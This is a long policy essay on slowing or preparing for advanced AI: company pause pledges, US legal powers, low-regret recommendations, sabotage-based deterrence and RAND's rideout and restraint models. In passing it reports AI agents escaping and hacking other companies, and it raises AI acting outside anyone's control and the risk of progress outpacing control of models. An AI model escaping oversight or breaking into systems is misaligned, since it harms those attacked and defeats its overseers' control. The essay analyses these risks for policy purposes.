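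Hidden training is much harder to detect. Anthropic conceded in a June post that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026). Evaluators inside a company could help if they could interview staff and see what the company's chips were doing, including any chips it rented elsewhere. They would not have to reveal how the company trains its models, but they would have to be free to announce that it had resumed training. Evaluators bound by METR's redaction terms at Anthropic could not guarantee a rival that they would make that announcement.

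The companies would also need to agree on what counts as stopping. Hahn objects in *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions* that Anthropic accepts that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides, but answers none of these questions. In 2023 Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI suggested settling some of these questions in advance. He told Marketplace's *You realized the AI you're creating may be dangerous. Now what?* that several developers could hire the same auditor and sign contracts requiring a pause whenever a model failed specific safety tests. Irving would let the first company define its own pause, which makes a pause easier to begin but leaves more room to argue about whether a rival has matched it.

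A company could instead promise to stop only once its rivals agree to. Irving doubts that this promise is easier to get, although it sounds safer, because the company would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals intend, which companies seldom do. His own plan has the same difficulty when the leader has to decide whether to resume. A rival might cancel one training run and continue another, and investors would press the leader to call that a refusal.

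### Promises that companies have already weakened

In 2023 Anthropic promised to halt work that might be dangerous. In February 2026 it weakened the promise, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It said the policy environment had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. The new rule is almost the reverse of Irving's proposal, since Anthropic would stop only if it were well ahead. On the public evidence from November, it probably doesn't have that lead.

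OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause protects a careful company from losing ground to a less careful competitor. But if every company has one, the least careful company can lower the standard for the others. Irving's pause has the same weakness, because one company that resumes training gives the rest a reason to do the same.

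A company can rewrite its own promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Contracts with a shared auditor would make that harder, and a law would make it harder still. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe of AI Safety Connect, which brings governments and AI companies together, proposes starting with voluntary pledges and moving to binding rules. His model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no limits on harmful chemicals but led within about two years to the Montreal Protocol, which did. Anthropic and OpenAI would struggle to maintain a voluntary pause for that long. They would also need a government willing to replace it with binding rules, and President Trump has rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China.

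## Preparing before restricting: the Institute for Progress and the Institute for Law and AI

A government that refuses to slow AI development can still prepare in case it later has to. The Institute for Law and AI and the Institute for Progress have each proposed how to do this, and neither asks for a slowdown today. Both want governments to acquire the information, staff and legal powers they would need in a crisis, and to restrict AI development only if evidence later shows that it is necessary.

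### Why prepare first

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, base the Institute for Law and AI's case on four assumptions. Transformative AI is a real possibility within ten years. Nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. Governments will have to oversee it to some extent because it will have military uses. The institutions for this take years to build, so governments can't wait until the technology exists to start.

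Winter and Bullock distrust early regulation because governments have been bad at predicting technology. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home audio recording, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. But they think doing nothing would be just as foolish, because AI might matter as much to armies as nuclear fission did. If an unprepared government panicked, it might harm companies without protecting the public.

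The strategy is "radical" because of how much Winter and Bullock would spend on it. They would fund a useful measure even if there were a 95% chance of wasting the money. As a rough illustration, suppose a badly handled transition would cost the world $10 trillion, a modest figure for something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. An agency with a budget of $84 million would then pay for itself if it lowered the chance of that outcome by one in 120,000. But a clumsy rule that raised the chance by one in 100,000 would add $100 million in expected losses, more than the agency's budget. So whether a measure helps or harms matters far more than its cost, and the argument depends on Winter and Bullock being right that their measures would rarely do harm.

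### What radical optionality would build

Winter and Bullock put information first. Companies would have to report details of their most advanced models to a government agency, including some too sensitive to publish. Separate transparency rules would require them to publish the rest so outside researchers could study it. Auditors would later check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it.

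Employees would be another source of information. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects staff who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job. Winter and Bullock want Congress to pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act or a similar law, which would protect people who tell an agency about a serious and specific danger even if nobody has broken the law. They note that it would probably have been legal for a company to release a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos without warning anyone.

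Governments would also need staff who can understand the information they receive. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and Winter and Bullock think even Britain spends far too little. They suggest higher pay, faster hiring and a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency.

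They want regulators, rather than legislators, to define which models a law covers, because regulators can update a definition quickly. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that applied only to models costing more than $100 million to train. The governor vetoed it, but the cutoff would have been out of date within months, since the Chinese company DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. The drawback is that unelected officials would decide which companies the law applied to, and the Supreme Court has been limiting how much Congress can delegate to them.

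Winter and Bullock deliberately leave out new emergency powers. Writers on AI governance long treated such powers as central, because the government would have to act within days against an escaped AI or an engineered virus. Winter and Bullock now fear that a government would use these powers against its own citizens or domestic companies. Radical optionality would therefore help the government understand an emergency but give it few new powers to end one.

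### The Institute for Progress on pacing

The Institute for Progress published its proposals nine days after the employees' letter on pacing. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) examines the letter's argument claim by claim.

Fist and colleagues find some support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research. AI is improving quickly at the engineering side of research and probably at "research taste", the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In one test on an open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97% in five to seven days, while two human researchers with similar time managed 23%, though two people are a small sample. They also cite a simple METR forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In August, evidence that automation was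 speeding up AI progress was mixed, because Anthropic reported a faster trend but Epoch AI's independent data did not show one. METR's October assessment of Anthropic makes an acceleration look more likely, at least at that company.

The dangers are harder to measure. Rapid progress might give attackers new abilities before defenders could counter them, especially in biology. It might also outpace companies' methods for controlling their own models, or leave one company with far better AI than anyone else. Fist and colleagues call these risks plausible rather than established. They also worry that frightened politicians would adopt crude measures, such as the proposed ban on new data centres.

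They think "pacing" is too vague to judge, so they propose their own version. Experts would decide in advance which kinds of automated research were likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power out of that work. The company could use them to serve customers and develop applications, or to make AI safer and society better able to withstand it. AI might still improve much faster than it does today. By contrast, the AI Futures Project would limit computing power for research straight away.

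Fist and colleagues offer several possible thresholds as illustrations:

- Models improve by more than a set amount in a given time.
- An AI finds an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system.
- An AI designs and manufactures an effective biological weapon that someone could produce cheaply with equipment on the market.
- Misaligned AI causes more than a set amount of harm.

Crossing a threshold would trigger only "consideration" of a shift in resources. CAISI might pay for some of the safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. The shift would be useful, but Fist and colleagues propose no way to compel it. They don't say what the government should do if a company took the subsidy and carried on with the dangerous research, or refused both the subsidy and the shift.

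### Five tests and seven areas

Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, admit that they aren't sure pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might do it badly. They therefore look for low-regret measures, which cost little or are useful anyway if transformative AI turns out to be distant. A measure should:

- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
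- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research and its risks prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Their 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. The table gives one from each.

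| Area | Recommendation | Who would act | Legal basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Make developers disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and report incidents | Congress | A new law | No estimate |
| State capacity | Expand CAISI to 184 staff who can advise senior officials directly | Congress | An annual budget | At least $84 million a year |
| Risk management | Write guidelines with danger thresholds and planned responses | CAISI | Voluntary guidance, which CAISI already drafts on misuse | No estimate |
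| Verification | Offer prizes for ways to check how others use their chips | CAISI and an industry consortium | A 2010 law on federal prize competitions | Mostly donations; a similar contest in cryptography paid out over $4 million |
| Resilience | Add broad genetic sequencing to the monitoring of travellers, wastewater and patients | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention | Existing monitoring networks | $80 million a year |
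| Competition with China | Stop sales to China of a class of chipmaking machine | Commerce Department or Congress | Existing export powers, or the proposed MATCH Act | No estimate |
| Diplomacy | Draft shared risk guidelines with China | White House | The existing US–China dialogue on AI | Mainly officials' time |

CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department, would have a central role in most of these proposals. The Institute for Progress wants the agency to place staff inside AI companies, sign research contracts with them and have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. It considers these arrangements more important than the agency's budget, because a large agency that nobody consulted would be of little help in a crisis.

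The verification prizes are meant to attract people to a field that, by some optimistic counts, has barely 50 people working in it worldwide. In a more ambitious version, each team would get a small cluster of chips, sign mock agreements with the other teams about how to use it, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for catching another team cheating. Fist and colleagues accept that contestants would attack the equipment less skilfully than a national intelligence service would, but a method that failed even in the contest would be a poor basis for a treaty.

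Better resilience could raise the level of risk at which pacing becomes necessary. The disease-monitoring system in the table would also detect ordinary epidemics, so it would be worth having even if fears about AI proved wrong.

### Export controls as a way to buy time

The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China and that its models are about eight months ahead in capability. America and its allies produce 50 to 100 times as much computing power as China, but Chinese companies offset much of that advantage by getting foreign chips. The US government has approved some sales, smugglers supply other chips, and front companies can order more from foundries such as TSMC. Chinese companies can also rent the best American chips abroad. The White House says that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3, the best Chinese model at the time,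 on NVIDIA chips in Thailand.

Closing these gaps and restricting chipmaking machines could raise the American advantage to well over a hundredfold. Fist and colleagues say this would add several months to the lead. Stopping distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, might add about seven more months. Fist and colleagues think the lead might exceed two years in the best case.

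This roughly follows from assuming that each tenfold advantage in computing power adds eight months to the lead. A hundredfold advantage would then give a lead of 16 months, and ending distillation would add seven more, for a total of 23. But the two gains may overlap. Fist and colleagues point out that a developer with less computing power has to train smaller models, which learn less from distillation. Tighter chip controls would therefore already remove part of the benefit of distillation. The seven-month figure comes from the American AI industry, which has an interest in making distillation look important.

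A thief could wipe out the lead by copying an advanced model's weights, the numbers that training produces. The institute says AI companies can't currently stop well-resourced state-backed thieves from doing this, so it wants the government to build a highly secure data centre. RAND estimates that a first version would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million.

Even a two-year lead would make AI safer only if American companies used it for safety. The institute suggests that the lead would let them move computing power away from automated research, but none of its export controls would require them to. Its two other recommendations, on electricity supply and data-centre permits, would help them build more computing power for any purpose, including the research that worries the institute.

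### What existing law allows

The American president can do a lot to govern AI without Congress. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme to give the government access to frontier models 30 days before release. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* adds that the order told the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists.

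Stronger powers come mainly from the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents direct industry for "national defense", a term Congress has defined more and more broadly. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a 2024 memo from the Institute for Law and AI, ranks the Act first among the laws that might apply. Four parts of the Act are relevant.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president demand information from companies. The Biden administration used it from January 2024 to make developers report on their most powerful models, and later proposed a permanent rule. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. LawAI considers the legal objections raised publicly to be weak, but notes that earlier surveys under this section recorded the state of an industry at a single point in time, so an indefinite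 duty to report in peacetime was unusual.

Section 708 lets companies cooperate under voluntary agreements that the president has approved, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits. They could agree to share safety research, or even to pause or pace increases in the size of training runs. This would largely answer the worry that competition law forbids AI companies from slowing down together.

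Agencies can hire experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them more. The president can also set up a reserve of executives for emergencies, though the programme has no active units.

**Priorities and allocations.** Title I lets the president put some contracts ahead of others and allocate scarce goods. In theory, he could reserve chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order companies that didn't to put other work before frontier AI. LawAI calls this an unprecedentedly aggressive use of Title I and thinks it unlikely. No president has used the allocation power since the Cold War.

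The memo gave September 2025 as the Act's expiry date. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the president used the power over voluntary agreements in June 2026, but other sections may have lapsed. Existing powers can also take a long time to use. The Pentagon official in charge had been trying to launch an agreement among arms manufacturers since about September 2025. If AI companies took as long, they would need to start about nine months before they wanted to slow down.

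LawAI believes no existing law gives the president a complete system for licensing AI. The legal publication Lawfare considered the narrower question of whether he could make companies submit models for vetting. After a preliminary review, it found only the Defense Production Act to be a serious candidate for a legal basis and dismissed two other emergency laws.

Export controls have a firmer legal basis, because the Commerce Department can already tighten the rules on chips and chipmaking machines. A statute would be harder for a later administration to reverse, though. The department generally can't use these rules to stop a company from publishing a model openly. The government could also begin some of the verification research now, since the National Science Foundation has set aside $1.5 billion over a decade for a programme that could include it.

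Congress would have to approve CAISI's larger budget, protect whistleblowers when nobody has broken the law, and create a lasting duty to report. The Biden rule disappeared with a change of president, which is a good reason not to base a reporting system on emergency powers alone.

### Reporting on automated research

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would create part of that duty. Developers would have to publish how they review risks before using a model inside the company, send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks of internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The Institute for Progress notes that neither California's nor New York's law would have required OpenAI to disclose that its agents had escaped and hacked other companies.

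Such a reporting duty would easily pass the test on targeting if it applied to a few frontier developers and restricted nothing. It would fail if it covered every company that used AI to help write AI software, because nearly all companies that write such software do this. It would also do well on allowing existing AI to spread, since companies could keep selling their products while they filed reports.

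Reporting would be a small burden even if automated research stalled. Winter and Bullock estimate that under the Biden proposal about five companies would each have sent the government an email every few months. Reports on internal use would require more work, but they would still be useful, because officials would see the stall in them and could stop preparing for something that was not happening.

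The institute wants companies to publish figures on how much of their research AI does and how fast their models are improving, but it opposes requiring this by law. It would require disclosure only of risk management, incidents and the documents that set out how a model should behave. Under a voluntary system, however, companies that publish these figures expose themselves to criticism and copying that secretive companies avoid. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes the information available now as almost entirely patchy and voluntary. By the institute's own test on cautious companies, a confidential duty to report the figures to the government looks better than a request to publish them.

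The thresholds would also depend on the same figures. If CAISI set one for the speed of improvement, a company close to it could stop publishing its figures, or withhold revealing details, as Anthropic did from METR's report.

The risk of misuse depends on who holds the reports. An official who could read every company's research plans might leak them or use them to favour a political ally. Access to the reports is much less dangerous than the power to license or forbid research, and Congress could limit it further by specifying who may see them and for what purpose. A law that did so would pass all five tests, though the government would still only learn from it that something was happening.

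### When the warning comes too late

A threshold has to leave enough time to act. In *Should we pace AI self improvement*, Fist and Khan consider a scenario in which jumps as large as the one to Mythos happen every week or even every day. If officials needed 90 days to confirm that a company had crossed a threshold and to move its resources, its models would make about 13 weekly jumps in that time. The threshold would have to sit at least 13 jumps below the dangerous level. Models at that point might look quite harmless, so a government that insisted on evidence of danger would have little reason to set the threshold there.

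Several of the illustrative thresholds would give hardly any warning, because the emergency has already begun once an AI can break common encryption or has caused serious harm. A threshold for the speed of progress would give earlier warning, but that speed is hard to measure. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic ranged from 1.5 to 2.8, so it could not have shown whether the company had crossed a threshold set at a doubling of speed.

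The institute proposes writing the guidelines now, so that officials don't have to invent a response during the crisis. It asks how long policymakers would have if progress stayed exponential, but doesn't answer. Winter and Bullock accept that preparation may eventually stop being enough, but don't say how a government would recognise when it had. A reader of Bullock (2026), a shorter version of the essay, called recognising that moment the harder problem. It would be harder still if companies automated AI research in 2027, before the new institutions were ready.

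Winter and Bullock urge even supporters of stricter rules to back their preparatory measures, because a treaty against frontier AI has no realistic chance in the near future. MIRI advises against smaller steps that let research continue. Better information and more expert officials would surely help inspectors under MIRI's treaty, so the two aims are compatible in principle. The political risk is that a government that had spent money on preparation might feel it had dealt with the problem and be slower to do anything else.

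### Powers that a government might abuse

On 24 February 2026, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic unless it supplied its technology on the Pentagon's terms. The company had refused to allow its AI to be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance (Rozenshtein, 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*). Winter and Bullock see the threat as an apparent abuse of powers meant for wartime. But they admit that in a real emergency, people might want the government to be able to make a company change a dangerous model quickly.

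The Act already gives presidents wide discretion. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, complains that administrations of both parties have come to use it as a general tool for economic intervention. Winter and Bullock avoid making this worse by not proposing to expand the Act, but the threat to Anthropic relied on existing law.

They defend the measures they do propose as too mild to be easily abused. In *Import AI 456* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark agrees with all their recommendations but doubts this defence. He notes that a determined government tends to find a more forceful use for a power than its drafters imagined. Bullock concedes in his shorter article that he can't promise this won't happen, but argues that companies would still be better off with competent regulators than ignorant ones if the public suddenly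 demanded action.

Winter and Bullock would rely on oversight by Congress and the White House, but the White House is a poor safeguard when the president misuses the power. A reader of Bullock's article raised the related concern that a Supreme Court ruling in June, which let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, would make expert, independent regulation harder to build. Winter and Bullock's best answer is a law forbidding officials from using AI systems that will carry out illegal orders. Researchers would first need a reliable test for such systems, and the government would have to accept the results.

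### Whether a bigger lead helps with China

One reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the American lead would mean continuing the research that pacing is supposed to restrain. Fist and Khan do not appear to have replied. Their report contains a partial answer, because chip controls and better security would extend the lead mostly by slowing China down rather than by speeding America up. But it is hard to see how the chip controls satisfy the institute's own test on targeting, since a ban on selling chipmaking machines to China would affect its hospitals and car makers as well as any dangerous AI research.

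Fist and colleagues expect a larger lead to give Washington more leverage in negotiations. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nuclear weapons while competing in almost everything else. Being further behind might well make China keener on an agreement, and the AI Futures Project thinks China would accept Plan A for the same reason. But the further ahead the United States gets, the more it would give up by agreeing to a tie, and China would have reason to suspect that any proposed limit was another way to keep China behind. Fist and colleagues do not answer this objection in the report.

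They also hope that better verification would make up for a lack of trust. *Racing to Ruin*, a theoretical study by researchers at MIT and Columbia summarised by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*, suggests that it might not. In the study's model, two rival companies move closer to disaster as they improve their technology, and each would prefer the other to stop first. When trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each company loses less by waiting to see whether the other stops. Only when detection becomes fast enough do both stop without outside enforcement. If governments behave in the same way, the institute's verification research would have to succeed almost completely before it helped, and export controls that reduced trust in the meantime could leave the two countries racing, as the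 companies do when trust is low.

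## Keeping the peace between rival states: mutual sabotage and RAND's "Rideout" strategy

If the United States and China keep racing to develop AI, each has reason to fear that the other will get far enough ahead to dominate it. That fear could start a war before anyone has built a system powerful enough to make this possible. Two strategies try to prevent such a war without a treaty to halt development or a negotiated slowdown. One relies on threats to sabotage any project that goes too far. The other, from the American research institute RAND, would prepare the United States so that it did not have to act at once if a rival made a breakthrough.

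### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in 2025, assumes that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence undisturbed. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their best-known idea is "mutually assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), which Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, describe as an analogue of nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, no state would make an aggressive bid for AI dominance, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

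The sabotage could range from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang prefer this approach to a worldwide moratorium, which they doubt anyone could verify, and to an American attempt to gain a monopoly, which they expect rivals to attack.

A state whose AI project fails loses machines and time but can try again, whereas a nuclear war would destroy both sides' cities. The threat of sabotage therefore has to deter mainly by making success unlikely. Suppose a state has a probability *p* of finishing before anyone stops it, the dominance it would gain is worth *W*, and its loss from failure is *C*. The attempt is worthwhile if *pW* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*. At a 10% chance of success, dominance would have to be worth more than nine times the loss from failure. At 36%, the threshold falls to about 1.8 times.

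Even if rivals have an 80% chance of noticing a superintelligence project in time, and an 80% chance of then disabling it, the project has a 36% chance of success. Leaders who think superintelligence would let them rule the world might well accept those odds.

### Can rivals see the project?

Satellites can find most very large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are being used to serve customers or to design the next model. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Assessments of its capabilities are also imprecise and often wrong, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead.

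Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate the company's speed-up only within a wide range. Spies would not have to accept the company's redactions, but they would rarely get that kind of access.

False alarms are as much of a problem as missed projects. Suppose there are 200 large AI projects, of which ten are real attempts to build superintelligence, and an intelligence agency classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It would flag nine of the real attempts and 19 of the harmless projects, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. A government that acted on all of them would mostly be attacking ordinary companies.

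Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest more openness between rivals, including inspections done partly by AI. That would help, but it raises much of the same difficulty as verifying a treaty. A government that would refuse data centre inspections meant to enforce a slowdown has little reason to accept inspections that help rivals choose targets for sabotage.

### Can they disable it?

MAIM looks feasible because data centres are large and difficult to defend. But destroying one would not destroy copies of a model stored elsewhere, and a determined state could rebuild. Sabotage would usually only delay a rival, so the saboteur would have to be able to repeat it.

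AI might also take away the means of sabotage. In RAND's crisis game "Cyber Surprise", American intelligence learns that China has built a system called LING MAO that finds and repairs flaws in software, and long-standing American access to Chinese networks begins to disappear. The newsletter article *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* reports that many players wanted to sabotage the system or exploit their remaining access before they lost it, and that several described the choice as "use-it-or-lose-it".

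This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a project may become harder to disable just as it becomes more threatening. A state that relied on sabotage would then have a reason to attack early, when it had the least evidence that the project was dangerous. It could still launch physical strikes after cyberattacks stopped working, but striking a nuclear power is a much graver decision than hacking one.

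Plan A, from the AI Futures Project, would address this through an agreement on mutually assured compute destruction. This would make the threat more reliable, but it requires the kind of negotiated deal that MAIM is supposed to work without.

### Would the response stay limited?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want rivals to agree in advance on what counts as escalation, and suggest building data centres far from cities. Remote sites would reduce deaths from a strike but do less to limit the economic damage, because the same machines might run services for banks, hospitals and factories.

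Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official, calls talk of bombing data centres irresponsible. In his talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he warns that the idea is taking hold in capitals around the world, and that governments may be more tempted by pre-emptive war as they come to see AGI as a permanent strategic advantage. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) considers preventive war especially plausible if the leading state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate others.

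Covert sabotage is meant to avoid such a war, but secrecy carries its own risks. Rendall and his co-authors note that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already weakened it, so both sides could expect to win. The victim might also blame the wrong country. In the Cyber Surprise game, players could not tell whether China had ordered the attacks on American industry, its AI had acted outside anyone's control, or a third party was exploiting the confusion. Officials can no longer dismiss the possibility that an AI acted without orders, because OpenAI's agents broke into other companies in July 2026.

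Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players that can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each country does better by sabotaging the other, so both do. This result offers little reassurance to MAIM's supporters, who hope the threat of sabotage will make carrying it out unnecessary.

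Root then adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" that might come from an AGI breakthrough, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible only when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology.

The results depend on the payoffs Root assumes, but they suggest that MAIM is more convincing as a forecast of how states would behave than as a plan for peace. Great powers would probably interfere with a project they believed would let a rival rule them, but it is much less clear that they would wait for good evidence or stop after one attack.

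### Does the winner take all?

Both the urge to race and the urge to sabotage become stronger if leaders think the first country to build AGI will dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define AGI as AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, and they identify four assumptions behind the argument for racing to build it:

- Someone can build AGI soon.
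- Whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to achieve complete world domination.
- A country's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is already racing, or probably will.

If all four hold, the race resembles a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose this view, illustrate it with a payoff table. Only the ranking of the numbers matters, and country A's payoff comes first in each cell.

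| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

The matrix leaves out the danger that racing creates for everyone, including the winner. Suppose each country that races adds a risk of catastrophe that costs both countries *c* points. If A races alone, it gets 4 − *c*. If both race, each gets 2 − 2*c*. Racing is still always better when *c* is below 1, and holding back is always better when *c* is above 2. Between 1 and 2, each country does best by making the same choice as the other.

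In that middle range, the outcome depends largely on what each country believes about the other. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American politician who declares that China is racing could still help start a race, because he may persuade his own government to race and China would then have good reason to follow.

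The assumption that superintelligence would give one state a decisive advantage is also doubtful. Some analysts worry that it could find and destroy an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a perfect missile defence, so that nuclear weapons no longer deterred anyone. The political scientist James Fearon argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that states could defeat such efforts with countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough before it gives a lasting advantage. Even a brilliant weapon design would also have to go through procurement and manufacturing.

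A decisive advantage may still be possible, since an intelligence explosion might produce so many advances at once that spies and countermeasures could not keep up. But a country that acts as though the winner will take everything may start a war over an advantage that would never have appeared. Rendall and his co-authors similarly argue that even unfounded fears of a nuclear first strike could make governments quicker to use force in a crisis.

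### Riding out the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, treat the belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage as itself a danger. They use "AGI" loosely to mean AI that is considerably more advanced than today's, matches or beats humans at a fairly wide range of functions, and can do much of the work of improving itself. They want the United States to put avoiding a strategic disaster first, whatever course AI takes, and to keep as many options open as possible for later leaders. Their strategy is not meant to win the AGI race or slow it.

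They recommend two main kinds of preparation. The United States should make its AI ecosystem more resilient, so that an attack or other shock would be less likely to disrupt American progress. It should also develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled military capabilities, which may change quickly. An enemy that did not expect a new weapon to be decisive would have less reason to use it.

The word "rideout" comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s, American and Soviet leaders feared that a surprise attack could destroy their nuclear forces, so they felt pressure to act quickly in a crisis. By the late 1960s, enough weapons would have survived a first strike to allow retaliation, so leaders could wait. Frelinger, who began his career as a nuclear analyst, says in a podcast from RAND (2026) that this made errors and misunderstandings less dangerous. He wants to gain the same kind of time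 during the transition to AGI.

However, resilience could conflict with MAIM. Under MAIM, China can deter an American bid for superintelligence only if it can disable the project. If the United States made its AI systems much harder to attack, Chinese leaders might think it was preparing a bid that nobody could stop. Cold War strategists had a similar argument about missile defence. Protecting retaliatory weapons was reassuring because it reduced the pressure to strike first, but protecting a whole country could suggest that its leaders planned to fight and win.

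An American plan to ride out the transition would reassure China more if it focused on protecting power grids, hospitals and military command systems. China would find it harder to interpret the protection of the largest training centres. But leaving those centres exposed would also help thieves and terrorists, so no plan can perfectly separate reassuring defences from ambiguous ones.

Frelinger and Mueller compare the AI transition to shooting unmapped rapids, where survival matters more than speed. They think governments have only a limited ability to influence the technology's pace, which is the weakest part of the comparison. OpenAI stopped training runs several times in 2026, and a government that can control chips can affect how much training happens. Governments therefore have some power over the pace, though they may be unwilling to use it.

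The strategy also works best if the transition is long. Frelinger expects AI to develop unevenly across fields, which could make the transition much longer than some people imagine. METR's tests fit that view, since recent models do well on software tasks with checkable answers and badly at designing new evaluations. If companies automated AI research in 2027 and capabilities then rose within months, there would be little time to strengthen power grids or develop new defences. Resilience against China would also do little about a misaligned superintelligence. Frelinger and Mueller concentrate on conflict between states, so their strategy would need to be combined with some plan for alignment.

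Other RAND researchers present resilience as a way to compete. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that a resilient country that loses the sprint to develop advanced AI could still do better than the winner. This is plausible if the benefits come mostly from using AI throughout the economy, but much less so if the first country to build superintelligence can stop the others from catching up.

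### Restraint between suspicious rivals

Michael Mazarr, who co-wrote RAND's commentary on MAIM, would go beyond resilience. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. There is a small precedent: in November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should make decisions about using nuclear weapons. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) suggests building on that agreement, because neither country wants a war started by a misunderstanding.

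Restraint over AGI development would be harder to maintain. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a two-stage mathematical model. Each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. The states then choose repeatedly, until AGI arrives, whether to comply with an understanding to hold back, race openly or cheat in secret. A government that does not know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying, even if it wants to.

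In the model, the threat of punishment also weakens as AGI approaches. Suppose that a state caught cheating loses the benefits of cooperation every month until AGI arrives, and that cheating brings a gain worth ten months of those benefits. If rivals have a 50% chance of catching the cheat immediately, punishment deters cheating only when AGI is more than 20 months away. Better verification helps, but even if immediate detection were certain, punishment would not deter cheating in the last ten months before AGI, because too little time would remain for the lost benefits to outweigh the gain.

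A state that expects to suffer in any catastrophe has some reason to act with restraint, but that may not stop a government whose main aim is to reach AGI first. RAND therefore recommends developing arrangements that tie a state's position after AGI to how it behaved beforehand. For instance, a country that complied might be guaranteed a share of the economic gains. That promise is hard to make credible, because a state that won a decisive advantage could refuse to share.

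RAND's other recommendations are more practical. Governments should keep registers of computing power, license and audit facilities, require incident reports, and invest in verification methods that do not reveal secrets. RAND regards these measures as part of national security as well as ordinary regulation. The United States might even consider helping China build its own oversight, because restraint depends on whichever country finds transparency more burdensome. The reasoning is sound, but a Congress that wants tighter export controls would be hard to persuade.

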